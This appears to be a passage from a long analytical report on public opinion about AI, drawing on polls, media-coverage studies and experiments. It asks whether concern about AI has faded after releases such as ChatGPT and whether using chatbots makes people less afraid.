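McClain and Park report that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Pew's figures may be lower partly because it offers a "not sure" option, which 14% chose in 2026. Quinnipiac's question, which sets no time limit, showed the largest change, from 56% to 70% in eleven months. The share of employed people worried that AI would make their own job obsolete fell slightly from 24% in 2023 to 21%, then rose to 30%.

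Young adults have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s in Pew's surveys who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. In Gallup's surveys, it rose from 62% to 75% in a single year, and the share who thought AI would create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Gallup also found a large rise in the share expecting fewer jobs among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%.

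Polls disagree on whether young people are now the most pessimistic age group, though the direction of change is better established. Quinnipiac University found that 81% of Generation Z adults, born from 1997 to 2008, expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of people born before 1946. In Pew's polling, people under 30 hold about the same view as those aged 30 to 64. In Gallup's, they are slightly less pessimistic than the average adult. CBS News, which polled 2,064 adults with YouGov in May 2026, also found that younger people were less likely than older people to expect job losses.

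People are less likely to get used to AI if it already affects them, or seems to, such as graduates applying for their first jobs. People who feel economically exposed also have less reason to get used to it, however familiar it becomes. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 59% of people in households with incomes below $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 30% in households with incomes above $200,000.

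### Before and after ChatGPT

Most of the American series either began after ChatGPT's launch or covered only AI in general. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two Swiss surveys about particular uses, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before the launch, and one of a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents said how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as spotting fake news, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis or releasing a prisoner.

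Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted humans to decide with no AI involved rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Women became significantly less accepting on five of the seven decisions, while men did so only on loans. People with university degrees changed relatively little.

Before asking these questions, the researchers told participants to think of AI systems already in use and their obvious further developments, and to leave out machines that surpass human intelligence, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. If participants followed the instruction, the growing opposition was not a fear of superintelligence. Opposition also grew to the use of AI in decisions that have little to do with a chatbot, such as releasing prisoners. This resembles the way sensitisation spreads from a stimulus to its surroundings.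 But much else happened in the 17 months between the surveys, and Baumann and colleagues claim only an association between the growing opposition and the boom in generative AI.

American local officials reacted differently over almost the same period. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 524 elected officials in towns, cities and counties in spring 2022 with those of 504 who were asked the same questions in May and June 2023. The officials' expectations of AI's effects did not change significantly, but support for government regulation increased, especially among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured it by 2023.

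The study found no clear change in officials' expectations, but it could have missed a shift of several points. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers showed each official only a random half to two-thirds of the questions about effects, so each comparison rests on roughly 250 to 350 answers per year before statistical imputation of the missing ones. Officials were also already pessimistic about some effects. Across both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Still, the study shows that demand for action can grow without a measurable increase in expected harm, perhaps because ChatGPT made an existing worry seem more urgent.

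### Other countries

Americans were among the people most worried about AI in a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, reported in *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned.

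Lower concern did not mean enthusiasm. According to Poushter and colleagues, the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries was "equally concerned and excited", and the mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. Awareness was also lower than in the United States. Pew Research Center reports that a median of 14% across the countries had heard nothing at all about AI, while its *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 95% of Americans had heard at least a little. Some of the lower concern abroad may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with AI rather than alarm that has worn off.

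The international survey also found that older adults, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less often were especially likely to be mainly concerned. The age pattern held in the United States in 2025, when 56% of over-65s and 47% of under-30s were mainly concerned. By 2026 that 9-point gap had shrunk to 4. One survey cannot show whether young people elsewhere are moving in the same direction.

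### Has stated concern habituated?

No poll series shows a decline in worry about AI among Americans as a whole that lasted beyond 2025. In Gallup's polls, worry fell for a year, levelled off and then rose almost to where it had been. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 cannot explain the rise, because Gallup finished its interviews in May and Pew finished in June.

Even so, some people may have become used to AI, most plausibly those in late middle age. Pew's plateau is also compatible with a shifting baseline, as in the small model of surprise, where steady progress produces a steady reaction. In that case, people in 2026 would be about as worried by newer systems as they were by ChatGPT in 2023.

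Two other results fit this account. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans fell between 2023 and 2026 by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice, but the share who saw more harm than good in AI barely changed. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and only 8% said slower, so Altman's "Why is it so slow?" does not describe the public's reaction.

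His forecast was about AGI, though, and none of the three general questions mentions extinction or a loss of human control. Worry about jobs, schoolwork or fake videos could explain every change in the table. The October 2025 Yahoo News survey included a question about the destruction of humanity, but one result is not enough to tell whether that fear is growing or fading.

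## Whether using AI makes people less afraid of it

Altman attributed the calm after GPT-4 to people having used it. The familiarity hypothesis is the more general claim that using a tool makes people less afraid of it because the tool becomes ordinary. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) use this hypothesis to predict that people with more experience of ChatGPT will worry less about AI, support its development more, and be more likely to believe that its benefits outweigh its risks.

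Using a chatbot could raise fear as well as lower it, because users learn what the tool can do as well as getting used to it. Someone who asks for a train time and gets nonsense may decide that the chatbot threatens nobody, while a translator who watches it finish a day's work in a minute may decide that it is a threat.

### Users and non-users

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether AI was just another advance that people would learn to use or a threat to humans and society. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 71% of people who used generative AI every day saw AI as just another advance, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Civiqs (2025) also found that the most frequent users, a small group, had highly positive opinions of AI.

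Earlier research found a similar pattern. Palm and colleagues cite German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits, and another study in which experience was associated with support for self-driving cars and robotic surgery but not for autonomous weapons. In their own survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024, experience with ChatGPT was one of the main variables associated with how worried people were.

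The pattern depends on the question, however. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* reports that both Americans who used AI and those who did not had mixed views on whether its current use is good for the country. Frequent users may not approve of what companies do with AI, even if they are more confident that people will cope with it.

None of these comparisons shows that using AI made anyone calmer, because people who already like AI are more likely to take it up. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 53 are calm about AI and 47 are worried. If 36 of the calm people and 14 of the worried ones start using chatbots, and nobody changes their mind, 72% of users will be calm (36 of 50), compared with 34% of non-users (17 of 50). That is almost exactly the gap Gallup found.

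People do seem to sort themselves this way. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users why they didn't use chatbots in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. Six in ten cited lack of interest as a major reason, and the next most common reasons were worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use one. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

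The same report also shows why "more favourable" and "less afraid" are different things. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 20% expected it to be good for society over the next 20 years, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. But the shares expecting it to be bad were nearly identical, at 39% and 41%. People who knew more were more often hopeful and less often unsure, but hardly less pessimistic. (Hearing about AI isn't the same as using it, of course.)

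National trends give a rough check on how much using AI could reduce worry. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from about a third in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, though the growth is approximate because Pew changed its question about chatbot use in 2026. If worry among new users had fallen by the full 36 points that separate Gallup's daily users from its never-users, national worry should have fallen by about 6 points (0.16 × 36), but Pew's yearly measure of concern barely moved over those two years. Either use has a much smaller effect, or something else was making people more worried.

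A panel study that followed people as they took up AI would be a better test. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers from about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, broken down by how much people use AI. Overall views were steady, with 39% expecting a negative effect on the United States and 18% a positive one. Those totals cannot show whether someone who started using a chatbot in April was less worried by July.

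### Young adults use AI more and like it less

If using AI were enough to make people less afraid of it, young adults should be among the least worried. The table shows Pew's February 2026 figures, as Gottfried and colleagues report them.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be bad for them personally | Not sure about society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% | 8% |
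| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% | 21% |

Older people's uncertainty explains part of the difference between the youngest and oldest. Among people with an opinion, 52% of under-30s expected AI to be bad for society, as did about 44% of each older group. The three older groups were about equally pessimistic even though their use of AI ranged from 23% to 61%.

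People in their thirties and forties use chatbots almost as much as people under 30 but are clearly less pessimistic about AI. Upper-income adults use chatbots at the same rate as people under 30, 66%, yet only 33% of them expect AI to be bad for society. Whether people have tried a chatbot therefore doesn't explain why these groups differ.

Timing also counts against the simple hypothesis that using AI makes people less afraid of it. ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every age group except under-30s, where it was already high. Yet the yearly Pew series shows that concern among under-30s rose sharply between 2025 and 2026, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* shows that their excitement fell.

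Women also closed an 11-point gap with men in the share who used chatbots in two years, although men still use them more often. Yet in February 2026, 33% of women expected AI to be bad for them personally, compared with 27% of men.

These group averages don't rule out a calming effect on individuals. Using a chatbot might make each young person worry a little less than they otherwise would, while a poor job market makes all young people worry more. CBS News suggested in May that familiarity might explain why younger Americans were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. But if using AI does calm people, the effect is too weak to outweigh whatever is alarming young people.

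Much of the AI that young adults encounter online may be unwelcome, unlike the harmless items in Zajonc's experiments. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 59% of adults thought they saw AI-made content online too often, and 56% had at some point mistaken something made by AI for something real.

### Good for me, bad for society

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. When asked about AI's effect on them personally, 50% called it good and 49% called it bad. Among people under 30, 65% said it was bad for society.

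The totals imply that somewhere between 7% (50 + 57 − 100) and 50% of adults called AI both good for themselves and bad for society. Few people were very enthusiastic, since only 3% called AI extremely good for them and 15% called it extremely bad.

Yahoo/YouGov offered a middle answer and found much less optimism about AI's effect on respondents' own lives. Only 17% expected a mostly positive effect, 34% expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 32% expected a mostly negative effect. When asked about humanity as a whole, 47% expected a mostly negative effect.

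People may expect less harm to themselves than to society partly because they judge their own lives by the chatbot they have now and society by what may come later. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pew asked about the next 20 years in both cases and still found 40% expecting harm to society and 31% expecting harm to themselves. People may also think they will personally avoid harm, but that cannot explain why, in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society and only 34.7% thought so for the average American.

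People are probably thinking of harms that affect some people severely or everyone indirectly. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many jobs disappearing and 54% of greater inequality. A retired teacher can fear all of these and still find a chatbot useful for recipes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 more workers expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

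Extinction is different because it would include the person answering. A third of adults in the ABC poll saw a high risk of it. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% of adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 32% expected it to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, so at least 21% gave the first answer without the second. Some of them may have expected humanity to be destroyed after their own deaths, since the question's only time frame was "at some point in the future", and others may not have connected the two answers.

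The 85% of chatbot users who found chatbots helpful were only about 49% of all adults, because 42% had never used one. In principle, nearly all of them could be among the 47% who thought AI unlikely to destroy humanity. The 85% also includes the 52% who found chatbots only somewhat helpful, and just 40% of users called their experience mostly positive.

### Why people use what they fear

People may have got used to AI in their behaviour while their beliefs stayed the same. Pew's Jeffrey Gottfried, quoted in The Next Web, takes roughly this view of his results: "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it". For this to count as habituation, people must have held back at first and then relaxed, as some probably did. In 2025, Gallup found that 64% of Americans planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025)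 found in March that 52% already used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. If both figures are about right, at least 16% of adults were using AI while planning to resist it, though convenience alone could explain that.

Some people have little choice about using AI. A worried employee whose manager expects AI-written reports will use AI and stay worried, and a student may feel that refusing means falling behind classmates. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks. However, Rainie found that 51% of users used these tools mainly for personal learning and 24% mainly for work. Even among users with jobs, 46% said their main purpose was personal and 32% said it was work.

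Age differences between products also suggest that most young users choose AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found, across several countries, that 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. ChatGPT, which people have to seek out, accounted for most of the gap. Age made little difference for Copilot and Meta AI, probably because they are built into products people already use. Schools may still push young adults towards ChatGPT, and these figures don't separate required schoolwork from use out of curiosity.

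Many people who tell pollsters that AI will destroy humanity may not firmly believe it. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 63% thought AI would probably become so advanced that humans could not control it, and 61% thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% therefore agreed with both predictions, which are hard to reconcile. The published results also show no "not sure" answers for these predictions, although 13% were unsure about AI's effect on humanity one question earlier. Some of the 34% who called destruction "somewhat likely" may therefore have had no idea how likely it was.

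Voters' priorities show the same pattern. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but 25% thought so and still left AI out of their top two issues. Only about one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two. According to SmarterArticles, about 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest ever on AI safety.

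A low ranking for AI among political issues is poor evidence that people don't really believe it is dangerous. When Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters for their top two issues in June, 4% named AI and 6% named the environment and climate change, while 46% named the cost of living. Many people who are sure about climate change evidently rank the cost of living above it. People may also leave out a danger that they think neither party can do anything about.

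In 2023, YouGov reworded a question about extinction so that it no longer presumed AI could end humanity, and stopped mentioning experts' fears beforehand. The result hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This makes it less likely that leading questions created the worry, but it doesn't show that individuals gave consistent answers.

Of the three explanations, a split between behaviour and belief fits the widest range of results, including the voluntary use and the steady national concern. Compulsion probably matters for a sizeable minority of users. Weak conviction is most plausible for fears of extinction, which few people have reason to think through, and least plausible for fears about jobs, which recur in poll after poll.

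### What data would separate the explanations

An experiment could separate the effect of using AI from the tendency of calmer people to choose it. Researchers would recruit non-users, offer a random half of them free access and lessons, and question everyone before the offer and six months later. Suppose 50% of those with the offer start using a chatbot, compared with 20% of the rest, and average worry falls by 3 points more in the group with the offer. The offer created 30 extra users per 100 people, so using a chatbot would have lowered worry by an average of 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 points among those who started because of the offer. This assumes that the lessons themselves did not reassure anyone. The result would not apply to people who would refuse AI even with the offer, and 40% of Pew's non-users thought they were not at all likely to start.

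The questions would have to cover today's chatbots and future systems separately, because a single question about "AI" would combine attitudes to both. If people have become used to AI only in their behaviour, their unease about chatbots should fall with use while their worry about future systems stays the same.

To find out whether people use AI because they have to, pollsters could ask whether an employer or teacher requires it, then follow workers whose firms introduce such a rule at different times. Workers who start using AI because of the rule should be more worried, or at least less reassured, than those who start by choice.

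It is easier to measure how firmly people hold their views. A pollster could repeat the extinction question to the same people three weeks later, with an explicit "no opinion" answer, and let them donate part of their survey payment to a group that works on AI safety. Someone who switches from "likely" to "unlikely" in three weeks without major AI news probably had no firm view to begin with. A refusal to donate would be harder to interpret, because the person might doubt that the group could help.

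## How news coverage rises and falls, and what it does to readers

Altman's claim about a two-week freak-out is partly about news coverage, which is easier to count than worry and leaves a dated record. Long before ChatGPT, researchers had described the issue-attention cycle and the moral panic, two patterns in how the press and the public react to an alarming discovery.

### The issue-attention cycle

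In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on environmental concern, the American economist Anthony Downs divided public interest in a problem into five stages. In the first, the problem exists and may already be serious, but only experts and campaigners care about it. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also very confident that society can solve the problem. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. In the fourth, interest declines because some people lose heart, some find the subject too threatening to think about and others get bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but still more than it did in the first stage, partly because organisations and policies set up at the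 height of interest continue to operate.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if it arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting in itself. AI risk meets the first two conditions fairly well but the third poorly, because AI companies keep giving journalists new things to write about.

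The cycle predicts that coverage will jump after a release, fall over the following months and settle somewhat above its old level. Discouragement and competing news would be enough to cause the fall, even without habituation.

### Moral panics

A moral panic is a period of intense and mostly negative public debate about a group or a topic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the idea in the early 1970s with a study of British reactions to two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) lists five features of a moral panic: growing concern, hostility towards the supposed cause, broad agreement about the threat, exaggeration of it, and a sudden, fairly short eruption. Exaggeration is hard to establish for AI because experts disagree about how large the danger is.

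The psychologist Amy Orben applied the idea to technology in 2020. In her "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", as Dubèl and colleagues summarise it, concern first builds around a new technology, which people blame for some worrying change in society. Politicians respond by paying for research. Researchers then study the technology without building on work about earlier ones. Finally, a new panic restarts the cycle.

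If a release sets off a moral panic, coverage should become both more frequent and more negative, and readers' views should then become more negative too. Habituation predicts that each comparable release will cause a weaker reaction than the last, whereas in Orben's cycle a new technology starts a new panic regardless of how many came before. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra would count as a new technology or as a continuation of an existing one.

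### How much coverage there was

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. In their abstract they report a tenfold rise in media attention, but their monthly average rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it, a little over sixfold. Even that may be slightly too high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

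Newspaper headlines about AI increased by a similar factor. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) covers 1,682 of them from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany. There were 273 in the half-year before ChatGPT and 1,409 in the half-year after. The number grew every month, from 44 in November 2022 to 446 in May 2023.

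Television coverage faded sooner. *OpenAI & ChatGPT Are Fading In The News*, from the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, counted weekly mentions of OpenAI and ChatGPT from November 2022 to about mid-2023. Mentions surged in January and February, fell, and rose again in May. They dropped off on general news channels, while the business channels Bloomberg and CNBC kept mentioning both names fairly often.

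These results differ partly because Sanguinetti and Palomo searched for AI in general as well as for product names, while the GDELT count followed one company and its chatbot. From April 2023, business channels talked more about "generative AI" and "large language models". Counting only "ChatGPT" would have made some of this change in vocabulary look like a loss of interest. But general channels did lose interest, since they dropped the old names without taking up the new terms.

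The excitement on general television lasted about two months, which is short enough to support Altman's claim about attention, but it began a month or more after the release. Newspaper coverage was still growing half a year later, though by then journalists also had GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause as new topics to report on.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015, after which the number climbed to a peak in 2019, declined, and surged in 2023. Between the two rises, coverage stayed well above its level in the early 2010s, as Downs would have expected. The second rise was much larger than the first. Habituation predicts the opposite for comparable events, but ChatGPT was hardly comparable with anything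 in 2019, because anyone with an internet connection could try it.

### Whether the tone became more fearful

Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a person at risk. The share of AI articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after it. Because AI coverage also grew, the 18 sites together published about 377 such articles a month, up from about 50. A general news reader would therefore have come across AI danger stories more than seven times as often, even though the emphasis within AI coverage changed only modestly.

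Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences with danger-related labels. Before ChatGPT's release, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them; in the others it was often a remedy, or its role was unclear. After the release, AI was the source in about two thirds. Much of the increase came from particular abuses, such as fraud, and from references to "AI risks" that named no specific harm. The number of articles mentioning fear of AGI rose from 15 to 100, but their share of the total stayed at about 1.9%.

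Sanguinetti and Palomo measured what they call AI anxiety, the impression that AI is an alien force beyond human control. They scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it did something human, and whether the headline mentioned a threat such as AI making people obsolete. The average score rose by 10.59% after ChatGPT's release, but it fell by 6.82% in the national papers and rose by 61.41% in the regional ones, several of which had barely covered AI before.

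The regional figure probably exaggerates how much individual papers changed. At four of the five regional papers, the figure rose by between 16% and 59%, less than for the group as a whole. La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten papers, had published many of the earlier regional headlines but expanded its coverage relatively little, so more anxious papers counted for more in the later average.

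In both groups the index began to fall in March 2023, even though the number of headlines kept growing. GPT-4 and the pause letter were both released that month, and Altman remembers a freak-out at the time. The index may not reflect such a reaction, because it scores headlines as less anxious when they name people or organisations. A headline reporting that Elon Musk had called for a pause in AI training would score lower for naming him, no matter how much it frightened readers.

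Paluch (2026) tested for short-term reactions more directly in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna. Paluch used software to score 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets by their positive and negative words, then compared the trend in tone during the 30 days before and the 30 days after the releases of GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The comparison did not include GPT-4.

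If a model's release frightened people for two weeks, the tone of news coverage should drop at once and then recover, so the trend over the following month should be upward. Only GPT-3's release was followed by a statistically significant change, and the trend turned downward. GPT-3 is an unlikely cause, since few people outside technical circles noticed it at first. It was released during the COVID-19 pandemic and three days after the police killing of George Floyd, so coverage may have become more negative for other reasons.

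For ChatGPT, the trend in tone became more positive in left-leaning and centrist outlets and more negative in right-leaning ones, a split not visible in the overall result. Paluch searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so the sample may leave out articles that mentioned ChatGPT without using that phrase.

Over the seven years, tone became more negative by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or roughly 0.2 in total. (A standard deviation is how far a typical article is from the average.) Meanwhile, language about the future became slightly more hopeful. Neither change is large enough for a reader to notice from one year to the next.

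Complaints that AI was disappointing predate GPT-4. Vicsek and colleagues also had coders read 208 articles from the same three newspapers, published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Most contained neither grand promises nor discussion of failed ones, but disappointment was more common than hype. More than half mentioned things that AI could not do well. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. These newspapers were thus describing AI as a useful technology with obvious limits when ChatGPT arrived, which may have added to the surprise.

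### Risk stories and business stories

Business stories seem to have lost ground to risk stories in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, the opposite of what we would expect if attention had moved from danger to products. The share of labels for danger assigned by Ryazanov and colleagues' software rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, while the share for businesses fell from 1.83% to 1.59%. These labels describe sentences, so they give only a rough idea of what whole articles were about.

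In the television counts, however, business channels kept discussing OpenAI after general channels had lost interest. By the middle of 2023, an American who watched CNBC would have heard far more about AI than one who watched only general news. Attention may have moved from danger to revenue without any journalist changing the subject, because those who kept covering AI were the ones who covered markets.

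Such a shift would also affect the tone of coverage, which depends heavily on who gets quoted. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion mainly presented benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. The Wall Street Journal, which published nearly half of the 208 articles, emphasised benefits in 58% of its articles, compared with 29% in The Washington Post. However, it did not hype AI more than the other two papers did, and some of its articles criticised the hype.

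Stories about AI risk also differ in the harms they describe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) started with 31,252 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used an AI model to find articles that described effects of AI and to sort the harmful effects by type. Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common type overall and in left-leaning American outlets, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use. Two Americans who read many alarming stories about AI could therefore worry about different harms, depending on which outlets they read.

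The counts by Paluch and by Vicsek and colleagues stop in 2024, so they do not cover the warnings of September 2026.

### A Dutch test of moral panic

Few studies of moral panics compare news coverage with what its audience thought. Dubèl and colleagues did so for ChatGPT. They analysed 2,056 articles about it that Dutch newspapers and news sites published between January and October 2023. They also surveyed the same group of Dutch adults four times over that period, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750.

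To estimate how much coverage each person had seen, the researchers multiplied the number of days a week the person read an outlet by the number of articles about ChatGPT it had published in the four weeks before the survey. Someone who read a newspaper five days a week would score 50 for that paper if it had published ten such articles. They then added up each person's scores for all outlets. They calculated similar scores for how positive or negative the coverage was.

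Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the questions about its effects.

| Survey in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Effect on society, from none (1) to large (7) | Will make society worse (1) or better (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

News coverage helped ChatGPT become well known quickly. Among people who had not yet heard of it, one study's model predicts that 54% of those with fairly high news exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But coverage had no detectable effect on people's views of ChatGPT's impact on society. After the researchers accounted for each person's previous answer, the estimated effects of positive, neutral and negative coverage were all close to zero, and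 none was statistically significant.

Dubèl and colleagues also found no moral panic. Coverage rose and then fell. Its average tone stayed about the same, though negative sentences became less common and neutral ones more common. People's expectations became slightly more positive, and they came to expect a slightly smaller effect on society.

The averages do weakly match Altman's pattern. In March and April, around the time of GPT-4 and the pause letter, people expected a larger and worse effect than they had two months earlier. By the autumn, their view of whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse had returned to its starting level. The researchers' model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so its trend begins with the March–April survey. The improvement in that trend may therefore be a recovery from this dip.

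The dip was only 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, though, and the group of respondents changed over time. Those who first heard of ChatGPT in the spring may have been gloomier than those who already knew about it, and some respondents dropped out later. Comparing only people who answered all four times would show whether individuals became alarmed and then calmed down.

Dubèl and colleagues offer three explanations for why ChatGPT had not set off a moral panic. ChatGPT may differ from earlier technologies because it mainly affects skilled workers, whereas moral panics usually concern children and other vulnerable people. Journalists and politicians may have learned to handle new technologies more calmly. Or a panic may still come, since few children were using ChatGPT in 2023. The third explanation is hard to refute, because a panic could always come later.

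The result about readers is also limited because people reported their reading habits only once, at the start, and the study had no data on which articles they read or what they saw about ChatGPT elsewhere. There was no panic in the coverage, so the result does not show how coverage affects readers during one.

### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and Nature made the same case in an editorial. In one version of the argument, technology companies benefit because speculation about future machines keeps people from examining the products on sale.

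Hoes and Gilardi tested this on readers in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject matter but not in style.

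The extinction headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31 points, a proportionally smaller increase that was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The headlines seem to have had a real but small effect, and its size depends on how researchers ask the question.

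Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about it rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The best evidence that such reading distracts from present harms comes from the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the effect did not appear in the third experiment, which had more participants. Across all groups in the third experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

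Critics could reply that they are mainly concerned with resources, not readers. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argue that pursuing AGI and trying to prevent an AI apocalypse both divert resources from present problems. An experiment with headlines cannot test whether research funders or lawmakers divert resources in this way. News coverage up to May 2023 offers little support for the idea that extinction crowded out other risks. AGI's share of the articles Ryazanov and colleagues studied stayed at 1.9%, while stories about fraud and other present abuses multiplied.

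The experiments cannot test habituation either, because participants read the headlines only once. To test it, researchers would have to show the same people similar headlines week after week and see whether their reactions weakened.

### A talk at Harvard

Longer arguments also change people's views, at least briefly. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. During the event, which lasted about an hour, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised counterarguments in a discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

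The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose by only 6 percentage points, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

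People who already knew the arguments changed their estimates less. The average estimate rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about the arguments and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This resembles habituation, but people have less reason to change their minds when they hear an argument they have already considered.

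Before the talk, people who had often heard these arguments gave estimates no higher than newcomers did. This could mean that hearing the arguments raises estimates only temporarily. It could also mean that only newcomers who were already worried chose to attend a talk with that title. The 89 respondents were about half of the audience, they may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker helped write up the results. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the first two problems and are cautious in comparing their audience with the general public.

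The responses from Harvard's audience and Hoes and Gilardi's participants do not refute Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that extinction messages have not produced lasting mobilisation. Both groups answered straight away and changed their stated beliefs a little, whereas lasting mobilisation means continuing to act. At Harvard, 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but agreeing did not require them to do anything. A better test would have been to ask them six months later whether they had joined a group, given money or written to a politician.

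## How AI researchers' views have changed

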